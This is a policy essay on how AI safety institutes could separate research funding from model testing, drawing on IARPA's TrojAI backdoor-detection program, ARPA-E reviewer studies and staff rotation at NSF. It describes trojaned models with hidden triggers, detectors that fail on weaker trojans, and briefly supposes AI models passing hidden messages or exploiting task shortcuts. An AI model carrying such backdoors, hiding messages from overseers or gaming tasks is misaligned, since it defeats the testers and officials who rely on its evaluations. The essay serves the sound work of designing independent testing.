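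The institute would study such things as whether companies' safety policies constrain them and what went wrong when there is an incident, leaving model testing to safety institutes and developers' own teams. Wallsten wants it to work without access to companies' models so that it never depends on their goodwill. A testing body needs that access, and an endowment would not stop developers from withdrawing it, though it would stop donors from withdrawing money. A testing body would also need a much larger endowment. At Wallsten's rate of spending, UK AISI's £66 million a year would require about £1.4 billion.

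Wallsten raises several objections to the plan:

- AI regulation may entrench the large companies that can best afford to comply with it.
- Some attempts to govern AI may amount to controlling computing in general, which may be impossible.
- Governments might do better to adapt arrangements they already have, such as aviation-style certification.
- Several overlapping bodies might work better than one.
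- If nobody can define the problem clearly, there may not be a single problem for an institute to solve.

Wallsten's answers vary in strength. Wallsten argues that separate bodies would still need shared concepts, and that the field has too few people to spread across many institutes at first. Wallsten also concedes that the case for creating something new, rather than adapting existing arrangements, is "contestable". The final defense is that wasting $12 million a year would be far less bad than discovering in a decade that nobody had done the groundwork. That reasoning would support almost any cheap institute, so it does little to show that this one is well designed.

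Wallsten raises a more serious obstacle to impartiality earlier in the proposal. Founders have the most influence at the start, when they choose the first board and write the mandate, and this body's founders would probably include the AI companies.

### When the tests go out of date

Supporters of the ARPA model can reply that a fixed test soon stops being useful when AI models change every few months. Once every new model scores near the maximum, the scores no longer distinguish them. An ARPA-style agency is flexible enough to adapt, but a body that took as long as NHTSA to add a test would be several generations of models behind.

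The record of established testers gives this reply some support. Warren's letter, which defends the Pentagon's testing office, also cites a December 2025 GAO review that found the department's testing policies out of step with leading practice. The policies for the programs that account for most weapons spending largely left out steps such as involving testers early. Wallsten, who is not arguing for an ARPA, makes a related complaint that safety institutes test models because testing is measurable, which may not be what the problem requires. A permanent staff with a familiar set of tests could easily fall into that habit.

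This is a good argument against fixed tests, but not against fixed rules about who approves a test and who may change a report. Under Title 10, the director approves a separate test plan for each major weapon, while the rules on reporting and conflicts of interest stay the same. An AI safety institute could likewise replace its evaluations as often as it needed to. To keep its results comparable, it would have to save the old versions and run old and new tests on the same models for a while. That takes computing and staff time that an ARPA-style manager, hired to produce something new within three years, would be tempted to use for other work.

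## The case for keeping research funding and official testing apart

Another option is for the government to use ARPA methods to invent safeguards and tests for AI, but leave official findings about models to a separate body, or at least a separate team. That way, nobody would evaluate work they had chosen and funded.

The worry is bias more than dishonesty. Suppose a program manager spends three years and £10 million on a tool for detecting hidden behavior in AI models. The manager picked the idea, defended it to the agency's leaders and chose the teams. When a minister asks whether the tool works, the manager will know more about it than anyone else, but will also find it easy to favor tests the tool passes.

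ARPA-style agencies have good reasons to look for enthusiasts, but doing so adds to the problem. Ilan Gur, ARIA's founding chief executive, said in an interview reprinted by the Good Science Project that funding research that led only to a successful new product would be "a loss for ARIA", because the agency should be starting industries. Someone who thinks on that scale may be good at choosing research but the wrong person to certify it.

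Few people have argued for this split in AI safety institutes specifically. The best evidence for it comes from IARPA, the ARPA-style agency for American intelligence, which pays some organizations to do research and others to test it.

### How IARPA tests the research it funds

Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said the agency spent a quarter of its budget on test and evaluation, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). Every six months, the agency decided whether to keep funding each contract.

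An IARPA program has "performers", who do the research, and test teams, who prepare data and score the results. IARPA's *Approach to Managing Organizational Conflicts of Interest* (2009) sets out who may do what. A company that gives the agency technical support, and so sees its internal plans, cannot compete for research money on any IARPA program. Other government agencies, federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs, which are privately run laboratories that a government agency sponsors), and similar centers at universities cannot compete either. IARPA can still pay them directly for work that the private sector can't do.

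IARPA wrote these rules mainly to keep the competition fair, but they also help keep the testing impartial, because the test teams come largely from the organizations the rules exclude. Maxwell's *The Role of Test and Evaluation in Social and Behavioral Sciences* describes teams made up of NIST, government laboratories and the university center where Maxwell worked. The teams' results can lead to a performer losing its place in a program, or to the whole program ending.

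Test teams also help decide what counts as a fair test. For Babel, a program on searching recorded speech, the program manager asked Maxwell's center to advise on which 26 languages to use, so that a method could not succeed just by suiting one language family. Maxwell would also like IARPA to pay test teams to look after the data once a program ends, since program managers soon move on.

IARPA separates the people who do the research from the people who test it, but the program manager who chose the research still has a large say in how to judge it. Maxwell says test teams work under the program manager's leadership, and IARPA's *Our Program Managers* lists "developing rigorous test and evaluation criteria" among the manager's duties.

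### TrojAI's sealed tests

IARPA's TrojAI program applied this arrangement to AI security. A trojan is a hidden behavior that an attacker builds into a model, and it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The program's first aim was to detect trojans in finished models before anyone used them.

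The Army Research Office and IARPA invited proposals in 2019, naming Jeff Alstott as program manager. Work began in 2020, and Kristopher Reese was managing the program by the end. The main contractors were ARM, Peraton, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute, with several universities working under them. The test partners were NIST, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

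NIST, now the American center's parent agency, played the central role in testing. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) reports that NIST developed reference datasets and ran detection methods on data that the research teams could not see. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains how the testing worked.

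For each round, the testers trained a large set of models and put trojans in about half of them. They made 19,264 models over the whole program. In the first round, in June 2020, they published 1,000 models and kept two sets of 100 hidden. The research teams used the public models to build detectors, programs that estimate the probability that a model contains a trojan. They packaged each detector to run without their help and sent it to NIST. NIST ran it on the first hidden set, on machines cut off from the internet, and posted the score on a public leaderboard.

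The testers considered letting teams run the tests themselves, but that would have allowed people to solve problems by hand. Even with sealed data, teams could submit a new detector roughly every 12 hours, so a team might gradually tune its detector to the hidden set. The second hidden set, the "holdout", was meant to catch this.

Choosing a score turned out to be harder than sealing the data. The testers began with cross-entropy, which for a single model is

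−ln(probability that the detector gave to the right answer).

Lower scores are better, and a detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a trojan scores 0.69. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance scores 2.3 on that model, and one that gives it a 99.9% chance scores 6.9, although both have made the same mistake. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones, which improved their scores without making their detectors any better at telling clean models from those with trojans.

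The program eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. ROC-AUC does not measure whether the detector's probabilities are accurate. That is reasonable when comparing research methods, but an official who has one model and wants to know how likely it is to be compromised would need accurate probabilities too. An official test may therefore need a different score from a research contest, even when both use the same models.

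Later rounds asked teams to remove trojans, and the testers devised a score called fidelity for this:

Fidelity = (share of successful attacks that the repair eliminates) × (accuracy after repair ÷ accuracy before).

If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 90% to 18% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A team could not score well with a repair that removed the trojan but ruined the model's accuracy.

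### What the testers found

The hidden data helped testers check for memorization. In a round that began in February 2021, one team's early detectors did very well on the public models but poorly on the hidden ones, which suggests that they had memorized the public examples. The team's next detector did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones. In the cases the testers examined, teams did not do significantly better on the first hidden set than on the holdout, so they had probably not tuned their detectors to that hidden set. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reached the same conclusion about the first round.

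A test outside the official rounds produced a more worrying result. In 2024, four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1 on a hidden set of large language models, which included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans, which NIST had trained but left out of the set. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. The sample is very small, but a research team with a perfect score has little reason to look for such a weakness, whereas a test team does.

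Reese and colleagues report that two approaches to detecting trojans worked, but neither works everywhere. Looking for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers is quick but does much worse on large models. Working backward to reconstruct the trigger was "arguably the most successful approach" in the contests but takes far more computing. Some clean models had picked up flaws that looked like trojans, which caused false alarms. Nobody found a way to guarantee that a trojan is completely removed, and the report calls large language models "a security crisis".

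The same report concludes that TrojAI achieved its core objectives. That conclusion isn't independent, because Reese, the program manager, is the report's first author, and the research teams and testers also contributed to it. The scores are easier to trust because NIST ran the tests and published the leaderboard and many of the models.

### The British arrangement

UK AISI and ARIA are separate bodies, but Britain's science department is responsible for both. Parliament created ARIA by law, and the department sponsors it.

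ARIA's main work on AI safety is Safeguarded AI, a program with £59 million in funding, according to a call for proposals from ARIA (2025). It aims to combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. The original plan was for a "gatekeeper" to use both to check an AI system's proposed actions before it took them. The program's Technical Area 1 builds the software tools, and Technical Area 2 was meant to train AI systems to do the modeling and proving.

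In a second call, ARIA (2025) invited applications by October 1, 2025 to run the second phase of Technical Area 2, from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. The agency canceled the competition close to the deadline. In a November account (ARIA, 2025), the program director explained that AI companies' models were improving so quickly that many of the abilities the new team was supposed to develop would soon exist anyway. The director already expected to select nobody, but had not thought of stopping the process until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested doing so immediately.

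According to the revised plan that ARIA published in 2026, the program moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the Technical Area 1 tools. The program would also concentrate on making society more resilient, on the grounds that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.

ARPA-style agencies exist to make this sort of decision. The applicants presumably lost some weeks of work, but the public may have avoided spending £18 million on something companies were about to produce. A testing body could not drop a series of tests so freely, because it has to keep its results comparable over time.

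UK AISI also funds research. Its Alignment Project offers researchers grants of up to £1 million, according to the UK government. This creates no conflict for most of the institute's tests, because companies built and paid for the models. But if a company adopted a safeguard developed with one of these grants, and the institute then had to report whether it could break that safeguard, it would be judging research it had funded. The institute could keep the staff who chose the grant away from that test, or ask another country's institute to repeat it.

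### Three American proposals

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed in 2026 that the American center, CAISSI, should share research on verification technology with DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). This technology would let companies or countries check how others are using their AI chips, so that they could trust each other to keep an agreement. The Federation of American Scientists has published two other plans. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would greatly enlarge the center, and *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* would set up a new FFRDC beside it.

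| | Shared role | Enlarged center | National AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would do or fund research | DARPA, NSF, and a consortium that the center leads with industry | A research directorate in the center | The laboratory |
| Who would test models | The center, with outside evaluators | An evaluation directorate in the center | The laboratory, with the center overseeing it |
| Cost | At least $84 million a year for the center | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | A few tens of millions of dollars a year for a small version |

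IFP's plan seems to come closest to separating research from testing. DARPA would build working prototypes, and NSF would fund the basic science. IFP cites as a precedent Vela, ARPA's project for checking that the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. But IFP wants several agencies involved because the work is urgent and DARPA knows national security well, so the government should try several approaches at once. It isn't trying to protect the center's impartiality.

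Parts of the plan would make the center less impartial. IFP wants the center to be the government's main evaluator of AI models and also to sign contracts with the leading AI companies, for example to subsidize computing for their safety teams. The center would then pay for safety work inside the companies it evaluates. IFP also proposes a contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements without getting caught. The center might help judge the contest or appoint the judges, but IFP suggests that national AI institutes, including the center, could also enter teams.

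The Federation of American Scientists' plan for an enlarged center puts evaluation, research and emergency response in different directorates under the same leadership. This would be easy to set up, but the separation looks weak. The staffing estimate counts evaluators and safety researchers together, as 40–60% of the total. As outside checks, GAO would review the center after three years, and the National Academies would study its scientific rigor. Those reviews could show that the center had judged its own methods too leniently, though probably long after people had stopped using the models concerned.

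The proposed laboratory is mainly meant to solve the hiring problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that covers nearly all federal workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. An FFRDC can pay more and still let its researchers publish. But recent ones have taken about 18 months to establish. This one would also both do basic research and test models, so it would often be using methods it had invented itself. The center could check the laboratory's work, provided it kept enough experts of its own. Federal rules already require an agency to have the expertise to evaluate any FFRDC it sponsors.

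The government could instead give a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) only the testing and pay other organizations for inventions. IARPA did roughly this in TrojAI, where two FFRDCs, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia, worked on testing.

### Would separate testers fall behind?

People who understand advanced AI models well enough to test them usually want to do research. The proposal for a national laboratory argues that deep research is important for attracting the best people. A body that only ran tests might lose its staff and then fail to notice when its methods stopped working. Experts are also scarce. IFP says that barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification, even on optimistic counts. Splitting the experts between two organizations could leave both too weak, and would lose any benefit from the ARPA elements working together.

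TrojAI partly answers this, because its testers kept doing research. They had to work out how to hide trojans in each new kind of model before they could test detectors on it. They also studied why detectors failed, and some of them entered their own method in an outside competition on making hidden triggers recognizable to people, where it came second in average recognition rate. NIST's *License* allowed agency staff to experiment with submitted detectors and use what they learned to design later rounds. Reese told AFCEA, a defense-technology association, that the research and test teams had together produced more than 150 publications. Separate testers can evidently learn a lot from researchers without choosing which ones get funded.

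Even so, TrojAI's tests fell behind. The first round had 100 models in its main hidden set, but the April 2024 round on language models had 12. The largest models in the program had 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading commercial models, and no round covered reasoning models or AI agents. Keeping funding and testing apart had little to do with this. Reese and colleagues say that good test models became harder to make as models grew, and NIST's test machine had only six graphics processors, later replaced by four better ones. UK AISI is much better placed because it has access to public supercomputers.

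The shortage of experts is harder to overcome and makes a complete split look wasteful for a small institute. Independent checking also costs money. If the Alignment Project followed IARPA's example and spent a quarter of its £27 million on checking, that would be nearly £7 million. A cheaper option would be to bar whoever chose a project from setting the pass mark, running the official test or editing the result. UK AISI could probably do this with different teams. The much smaller American center might need to borrow testers from elsewhere.

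People could still move between funding and testing. IARPA's 2009 rules let an organization switch from supporting the agency to doing research for it, or the reverse, although the government may restrict such moves. An AI institute could let a researcher who had run a grant program join the testers later, as long as they took no part in testing anything they had funded.

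## How much should one expert decide alone?

Even if different people fund and test research, an institute still has to decide how much power each of them should have. ARPA-style agencies give individual program managers a lot of power. The best evidence on how managers use it comes from ARPA-E, which asks outside experts to score every full proposal and then lets a program director disagree with them.

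### How a program director chooses

Many public funders rank proposals by average score. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, an application's overall score is the average of all voting reviewers' scores, as Cobb (2026) explains in *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*. Around half of NIH's institutes used to set a "payline", a cut-off score for funding. NIH has now dropped paylines, and its institute directors weigh the scores against the agency's priorities and budgets (NIH, 2025).

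Applicants to ARPA-E first submit a short concept paper. The agency encourages some of them to write a full proposal, and usually two to four outside reviewers score it from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants may reply briefly to the criticisms. The program director reads the proposal, reviews and replies, then sends a recommendation to the agency's director, who makes the formal choice and nearly always follows the recommendation. If a program director has a conflict of interest, a colleague handles the proposal.

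DARPA program managers don't have to consult outside reviewers, but Joshua Elliott told Statecraft that they present their choices at a "source selection meeting", where office leaders sign off. So nobody at either agency decides entirely alone, but program managers still have power because their superiors rarely overrule them.

### What ARPA-E's directors did with their freedom

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received from 2009 through 2015. All were for programs with a specific technical target, where one director made the recommendations. The agency selected 31% of them. Goldstein and Kearney also collected results from 165 projects that had ended by the close of 2015 and had received $393 million in total.

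To measure the directors' influence, Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals a simple ranking by average score would have chosen. If a program selected N proposals, the hypothetical cut-off was the Nth-highest average score. They call a project "promoted" if it scored below the cut-off and was funded because of the director's judgement. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a program that selected 22 proposals, more than half of which scored below the cut-off.

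Of the 165 finished projects, 55% were promoted. About 69% would have been if scores had made no difference, so the directors did not ignore the reviewers. An extra point on a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking.

The directors also departed from the average scores in a consistent way. They looked for proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported. A high top score improved a proposal's chances, while a low bottom score made little difference. Among proposals with the same average, the directors tended to prefer those that reviewers disagreed about, although this result is weaker without the proposals that had fewer than three reviews. They also favored proposals that a reviewer had called "creative", a word that appeared in only 2% of reviews. Several directors said in interviews that they ignored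 the scores and read the comments.

The promoted projects did about as well as the others in the short term. Three-quarters of all the projects had produced at least one publication, patent application or sign of commercial progress, such as private investment. Promoted projects were 2.6 percentage points more likely to lead to a patent application, but the margin of error runs from about 20 points less likely to 25 points more likely, so the study could have missed a large difference in either direction. But projects that would not have been selected if ranked by their lowest score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, and 11 points less likely to produce any publication, patent application or commercial progress. Goldstein and Kearney made 15 such comparisons, though, and at the loosest threshold they used, about one in ten comparisons would show a difference by chance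 when none exists, so luck alone could produce one or two such results.

They also could not see how the highly scored proposals that directors rejected would have turned out. And even the oldest projects had started only six years before the study period ended, which is too soon to judge an agency that hopes for rare, large successes. The study shows that directors used their freedom to fund more disputed ideas at no obvious early cost. It doesn't show that the public got better research as a result. (Kearney is an investor with a firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies.)

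Some evidence favors the scores. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2017 review of the agency, cites Li and Agha (2015), who found that NIH grants with noticeably worse review scores produced 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The chapter also cites a 2015 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that employees whom managers had hired despite low scores on a hiring test were less likely to stay in the job than those who had scored higher. Managers who overrule a measurement may see something it didn't capture, but they may also be wrong.

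### Why reviewers mark down new ideas

People usually defend discretion by arguing that reviewers are biased against novelty. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They gave each of 142 researchers 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

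Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty using the standard keywords that index medical papers. They took every possible pair of keywords in a proposal and calculated the share that had never appeared together in the published literature. A proposal with ten keywords has 45 pairs, so if nine of them were new, the share would be 20%. They then ranked the proposals by this share.

Boudreau and colleagues estimate that going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by about 2.7 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score.

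This estimate is less secure than the random assignment of reviewers might suggest. Boudreau and colleagues could not randomize the proposals' novelty, so they had to adjust for factors such as applicants' publication records. They had the necessary data for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. They also could not rule out that very novel projects are worse bets on average.

If reviewers do share a bias against novelty, adding more reviewers will not remove it, because averaging only cancels out errors that point in different directions. One remedy is to let a manager ignore the average, but the manager may have the same bias. Program managers are usually experts in the field they fund, and reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest away, apparently because they noticed more faults.

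### A dissenting reviewer and a dissenting tester

Suppose three reviewers each give two proposals a score out of five. Proposal A gets 4, 4 and 4, and Proposal B gets 5, 5 and 1.

| Ranking by | Proposal A | Proposal B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 4 | 1 | A |
| Average score | 4 | 3.7 | A |
| Highest score | 4 | 5 | B |

A manager could reasonably choose B. Suppose each project costs £1 million. A has a 60% chance of producing something worth £2 million, so it returns £1.2 million on average. B has a 10% chance of producing something worth £30 million, so it returns £3 million on average. B will probably fail, but the loss cannot exceed £1 million. The manager should still find out why the third reviewer gave B a 1, because "the chemistry is impossible" is a good reason to drop a proposal, but "nobody in the field works this way" may be a reason to fund it.

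Suppose three testers at a safety institute each spend a week trying to get a new AI model to help with a dangerous task. Two conclude that the model is safe, and the third concludes that it is dangerous. A team leader who is used to backing good ideas against a lone objector might be tempted to side with the majority.

Some invented numbers show why that would be a mistake. Assume that one model in ten has a serious hidden danger, that a tester finds the danger 40% of the time when it is there, and that a tester raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't. If the testers work independently and all three say "safe", the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 3%. If one of them says "dangerous", it rises to

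(0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 26%.

A majority vote would call the model safe in both cases. But finding a danger is fairly strong evidence that it is real, as long as false alarms are rare, while failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

The sensible response is to have another tester try to repeat the result from the dissenter's notes. Suppose the attempt succeeds nine times in ten if the danger is real and one time in twenty if it is not. Success would raise the probability that the danger is real from 26% to about 86%, and failure would lower it to about 4%. Either result would be a much better basis for a decision than the leader's opinion of the dissenter.

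The leader may have a good reason to set the warning aside, such as that the tester used a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, which the public will never get. The leader should write that reason down so that a colleague can check it. If a manager funds a bad project, its failure will usually expose the mistake, but readers of the institute's report never learn that anyone disagreed if a team leader quietly drops a warning, and that mistake may come to light only when someone misuses the model.

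### What discretion costs and what checks cost

One cost of the ARPA approach, which Azoulay and colleagues call "the dark side of discretion", is that the quality of an agency's work depends heavily on the talent of a few people. Across ARPA-E programs, the share of projects that directors chose against the ranking varied from about 30% to 91%, according to the National Academies, so an applicant's chances may depend a good deal on who is in charge.

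The other drawback is weak personal accountability. The agency's director has to defend its budget to Congress, but program directors leave after a few years, and a failed program does not necessarily harm their careers. Their reputation among researchers is an informal check. This check would probably be weaker in a safety institute, because outside researchers often cannot see the confidential evidence behind a finding about an unreleased model.

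Staff may also fail to use the discretion they have. The National Science Foundation (NSF) once let staff spend up to 5% of its budget on novel ideas, with less bureaucracy than usual. They used only about 0.6% of the budget, according to the Good Science Project, even though an evaluation found the grants highly successful at producing transformative results. Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E's culture pushed directors to take risks, which may explain why they behaved differently from NSF staff.

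Checks on discretion have drawbacks too, as ARPA's computing office found in the 1980s. Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, draws on interviews and histories to describe the change. In the 1960s and 1970s, a manager could discuss an idea with a researcher by phone. If they agreed, the proposal that followed was a formality, and the money could arrive within days or weeks. This process was not obviously fair, and researchers at universities outside the office's favored group complained of being overlooked.

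In 1984 Congress passed the Competition in Contracting Act to end "sweetheart" deals between the Pentagon and its contractors, as Charles reported in *'84 Law Angers Defense Contractors*. Agencies now had to advertise any purchase above $10,000 and wait 30 days for bids. The law also limited contact between officials and potential contractors. This did more damage, because ARPA's managers relied on those conversations to learn what was possible and who could do it. Funding increasingly took months. Charles reported that federal procurement overall was taking almost twice as long as before.

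Paul Losleben, a program manager, had twice his earlier budget but said he was "accomplishing less because I had lost the freedom to build the program". Another manager, Ronald Ohlander, whose budget grew from $14 million to $55 million, mainly complained about having to hire more staff. A third, Stephen Squires, got around the problem by inventing a looser kind of call for proposals, which DARPA later developed into its "broad agency announcement".

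These are mostly the memories of people the rules inconvenienced, and Gilliam doesn't measure whether the research got worse. But the case suggests that checks should be stricter for larger sums and should test whether a manager's choice is sound. The advertising rule covered small and large purchases alike, and the limits on contact restricted conversations without testing the manager's choice. Alexander McKenzie, who worked on the ARPANET for the contractor BBN, thought close financial control was probably more important for projects costing millions than for those costing tens or hundreds of thousands.

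It also matters who does the checking. The EFI Foundation (2026) opposes a proposed federal rule that would make senior appointees review research awards. It estimates that the Energy Department's 81 such appointees would each spend about 16 working days a year on these reviews. That is a modest amount of time, but the foundation points out that political appointees generally lack the training to judge the science.

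### Subjects, methods and findings

Goldstein and Kearney studied only research funding, so applying their results to a safety institute requires some inference. The institute has to decide what to investigate, how to test it, and what to report. Errors do more harm at each successive step, so a single expert should have less discretion at each one.

Choosing what to investigate is the decision most like an ARPA program manager's. Suppose a team leader suspects that AI models can pass hidden messages to one another in ordinary text, and most colleagues doubt it. A month's work would show whether the idea deserves more. If the leader is wrong, the institute loses a month of staff time, or less if it closes weak projects early. A committee that ranked ideas by average score might never approve the work. An institute that doesn't want to give leaders this much freedom could try "golden tickets",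 which IFP recommends to research agencies. A golden ticket lets one reviewer get a proposal funded when the others are unconvinced.

A leader's decision not to investigate something is more dangerous than a decision to investigate it, because if the leader is wrong, no result will reveal the mistake. Several people should therefore each be able to start an investigation, and no one person should be able to block it.

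An expert should also design the test, but should commit to the method before seeing how the model performs. The plan should state how many attempts the model gets, how much computing power it may use, what counts as success, and what score would be cause for concern. Otherwise it is too easy to find a reassuring answer. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to score a test, and each has an independent 10% chance of making a dangerous model look safe. An expert who picks one in advance will be misled 10% of the time, but one who chooses afterwards will have at least one reassuring score available 41% of the time.

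Outside experts should read the plan before the test begins, while any flaws they spot can still be fixed. But they should not have a veto, because if they are as wary of novelty as Boudreau's reviewers, they will object to some unfamiliar tests that are worth running. The leader could answer their comments in writing, as ARPA-E's applicants do, and then go ahead. Models also do things nobody planned for, such as finding a shortcut that makes a task meaningless. The leader should be free to change the method when that happens, as long as the report gives the results from both the planned and revised methods and explains the change.

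Nobody should issue a finding alone. An expert who did not work on the test should check the evidence and sign the conclusion, and a tester who disagrees should be able to record the disagreement. For the most important findings, someone outside the institute should also review the evidence.

All this has to be quick. UK AISI's findings on Mythos came out within a week of the model's announcement and would have been much less useful after a month of review. The institute could save time by treating warnings and reassurances differently. A tester who finds an apparent danger could immediately warn the developer and the responsible officials, marking the result as unconfirmed, while a reassuring report would have to wait for the second signature. Many of the warnings would be wrong. In the example of the three testers, a lone dissenter is mistaken about three times in four, which is a good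 reason to keep such warnings private until someone has tried to repeat the result.

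## Do short fixed terms help or harm?

ARPA-style agencies trust program managers with a lot of money, but usually employ them for only three to five years. A safety institute that copied this rule would regularly bring in people with recent knowledge of AI, but lose people who knew how its tests worked.

Short terms may attract professors and company researchers who would leave their field for three years but not for good. Azoulay and colleagues think the agency also benefits from a regular supply of new ideas. They compare the practice to one in Japan, where leaders commonly move between companies, universities and government. Many there believe this helps overcome the "bounded vision" of each.

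Short terms may also make people bolder. Yerger (2024), in *A Case Study on DARPA*, explains that recruits know from the start that the job is not a career. Doing it well won't bring a promotion within the agency, and backing a risky project that fails probably won't hurt their prospects. About a quarter of the staff leave each year, so those who remain may not know why the agency gave up on an idea. That can be useful, because an idea that failed ten years ago may work now, and few people who saw it fail are still there to object.

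But Yerger also points out that the agency may pay a second time for something that doesn't work. At a testing institute, forgetting earlier results can also make a finding wrong. If nobody remembers that an earlier model solved a task with a shortcut, the institute may mistake the same shortcut in a new model for a real improvement.

### How quickly an institute would forget

Suppose everyone at an institute serves one full term of T years, start dates are evenly spread, and the institute immediately replaces anyone who leaves. Then 1/T of the staff leave each year, and current staff have served T/2 years on average.

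| | Three-year terms | Five-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who leave each year | 33% | 20% |
| Average time served so far | 18 months | 30 months |
| Today's staff who will still be there in two years | 33% | 60% |
| Yearly hires needed to keep 100 staff | 33 | 20 |

DARPA's turnover of about a quarter a year is consistent with an average stay of four years, which falls between the two columns. A real institute would also lose some people before their terms ended and might renew other contracts.

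Suppose three people with unrelated start dates know how to run a particular test. Under three-year terms, the chance that at least one of them will still be there in two years is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Under five-year terms, it is 1 − (2/5)³, or about 94%. But if the institute hired all three on the same day to build the test, their terms will all end on the same day. Start dates therefore need to vary within each team, not just across the institute.

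Designing a new test also uses up part of the term. An ARPA-E director may spend up to 18 months designing a program. An expert who took that long to develop an evaluation would have 18 months left to run it in a three-year term, or 42 months in a five-year term. Neither is long enough for the designer to compare two models released four years apart.

Good records help, but people tend to leave out whatever seems obvious at the time. The institute could find these gaps by having each successor rerun the test on an old model, using only the written instructions, while the predecessor is still there to explain any difference in the scores. A three-month overlap would add about 8% to staff time under three-year terms and 5% under five-year terms.

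An institute's methods are easier to write down than its habits, such as reporting unwelcome results. With only fixed terms, nobody from the original staff would be left after three years to show newcomers that they are expected to do this. Each group would have to learn it from the one before, and a single bad year of hiring could end the habit. It would be safer to give permanent jobs to a few people who maintain the established tests, and fixed terms to those who invent new ones.

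### What is known about rotating staff

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the National Science Foundation, where temporary and permanent staff do the same work. Most of the temporary staff, called "rotators", are academics who come for a year or two, and none can stay longer than four. In fiscal year 2016, rotators held 178 of the foundation's 506 program director posts, according to GAO's *A Workforce Strategy and Evaluation of Results* (2018).

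Most rotators stay on their university's payroll, and NSF reimburses the university for most of the cost. This gets around the federal pay cap. In 2017, 63 of the 162 rotators on this arrangement earned more than the $187,000 maximum for senior federal executives, with an average salary of about $224,000. More than half of the 63 worked in NSF's computing and engineering directorates. A safety institute could borrow academics in the same way, but borrowing testers from AI companies on these terms would be unwise because they would still work for the firms whose models they were judging.

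The National Science Foundation's (NSF) inspector general has described "almost constant turnover" at the agency, especially in senior posts. A separate audit by the same office found that rotating executives generally lacked a working knowledge of how the federal government manages itself, and that NSF left them out of its performance management system. Temporary staff can also be easy to lose, since many have another job waiting. *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* (Harvey and Hiar, April 2025) reported that a travel ban was making some rotating staff reconsider the job.

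NSF often pairs a rotator with a permanent employee to make up for the rotator's inexperience. In November 2017, six of its seven scientific directorates had a rotator in charge and a permanent employee as deputy. One program director told GAO about a rotator who took an executive post without such a partner and whose unfamiliarity with NSF caused inefficiencies for a year. Another employee complained that when a rotator left an executive post, the job always went to another rotator. These accounts are only anecdotes, as GAO interviewed just seven people, but an institute that gave all its senior posts to visitors might have trouble keeping the permanent staff it relied on for institutional memory.

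There is very little evidence on whether rotators make better decisions. GAO found that NSF had never fully evaluated its rotator programs, partly because rotators work so closely with permanent staff that their contribution is hard to isolate. GAO asked NSF to examine what rotators contributed to its programs' results. *Rotator Study* (Freyman, 2022), NSF's response, instead examined where rotators came from, their race and ethnicity, and what they cost, but not whether they chose better projects. It found that rotators had been cheaper than comparable federal employees since 2019, partly because NSF now requires universities to pay a share, but the comparison leaves out living allowances and research travel.

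A more rigorous study, *Learning by Seconding* by Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, examined whether universities benefit when rotators return. It compared returning rotators' colleagues with similar scientists in departments without a rotator, focusing on 431 scientists who had no recent NSF grants. Those with a rotator in their department went on to raise about $138,000 more from NSF than the others, who averaged about $69,000.

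Interviews suggested that the effect arose because rotators pointed colleagues toward promising funding opportunities, helped them frame proposals and explained the procedures. One colleague said a rotator had helped work out "what the NSF actually wants to have in a proposal." The effect was stronger when the rotator had spent longer at the foundation. Its exact size is uncertain because Kolympiris and colleagues could not assign rotators to departments at random and had usable data on the departments of only 37 rotators.

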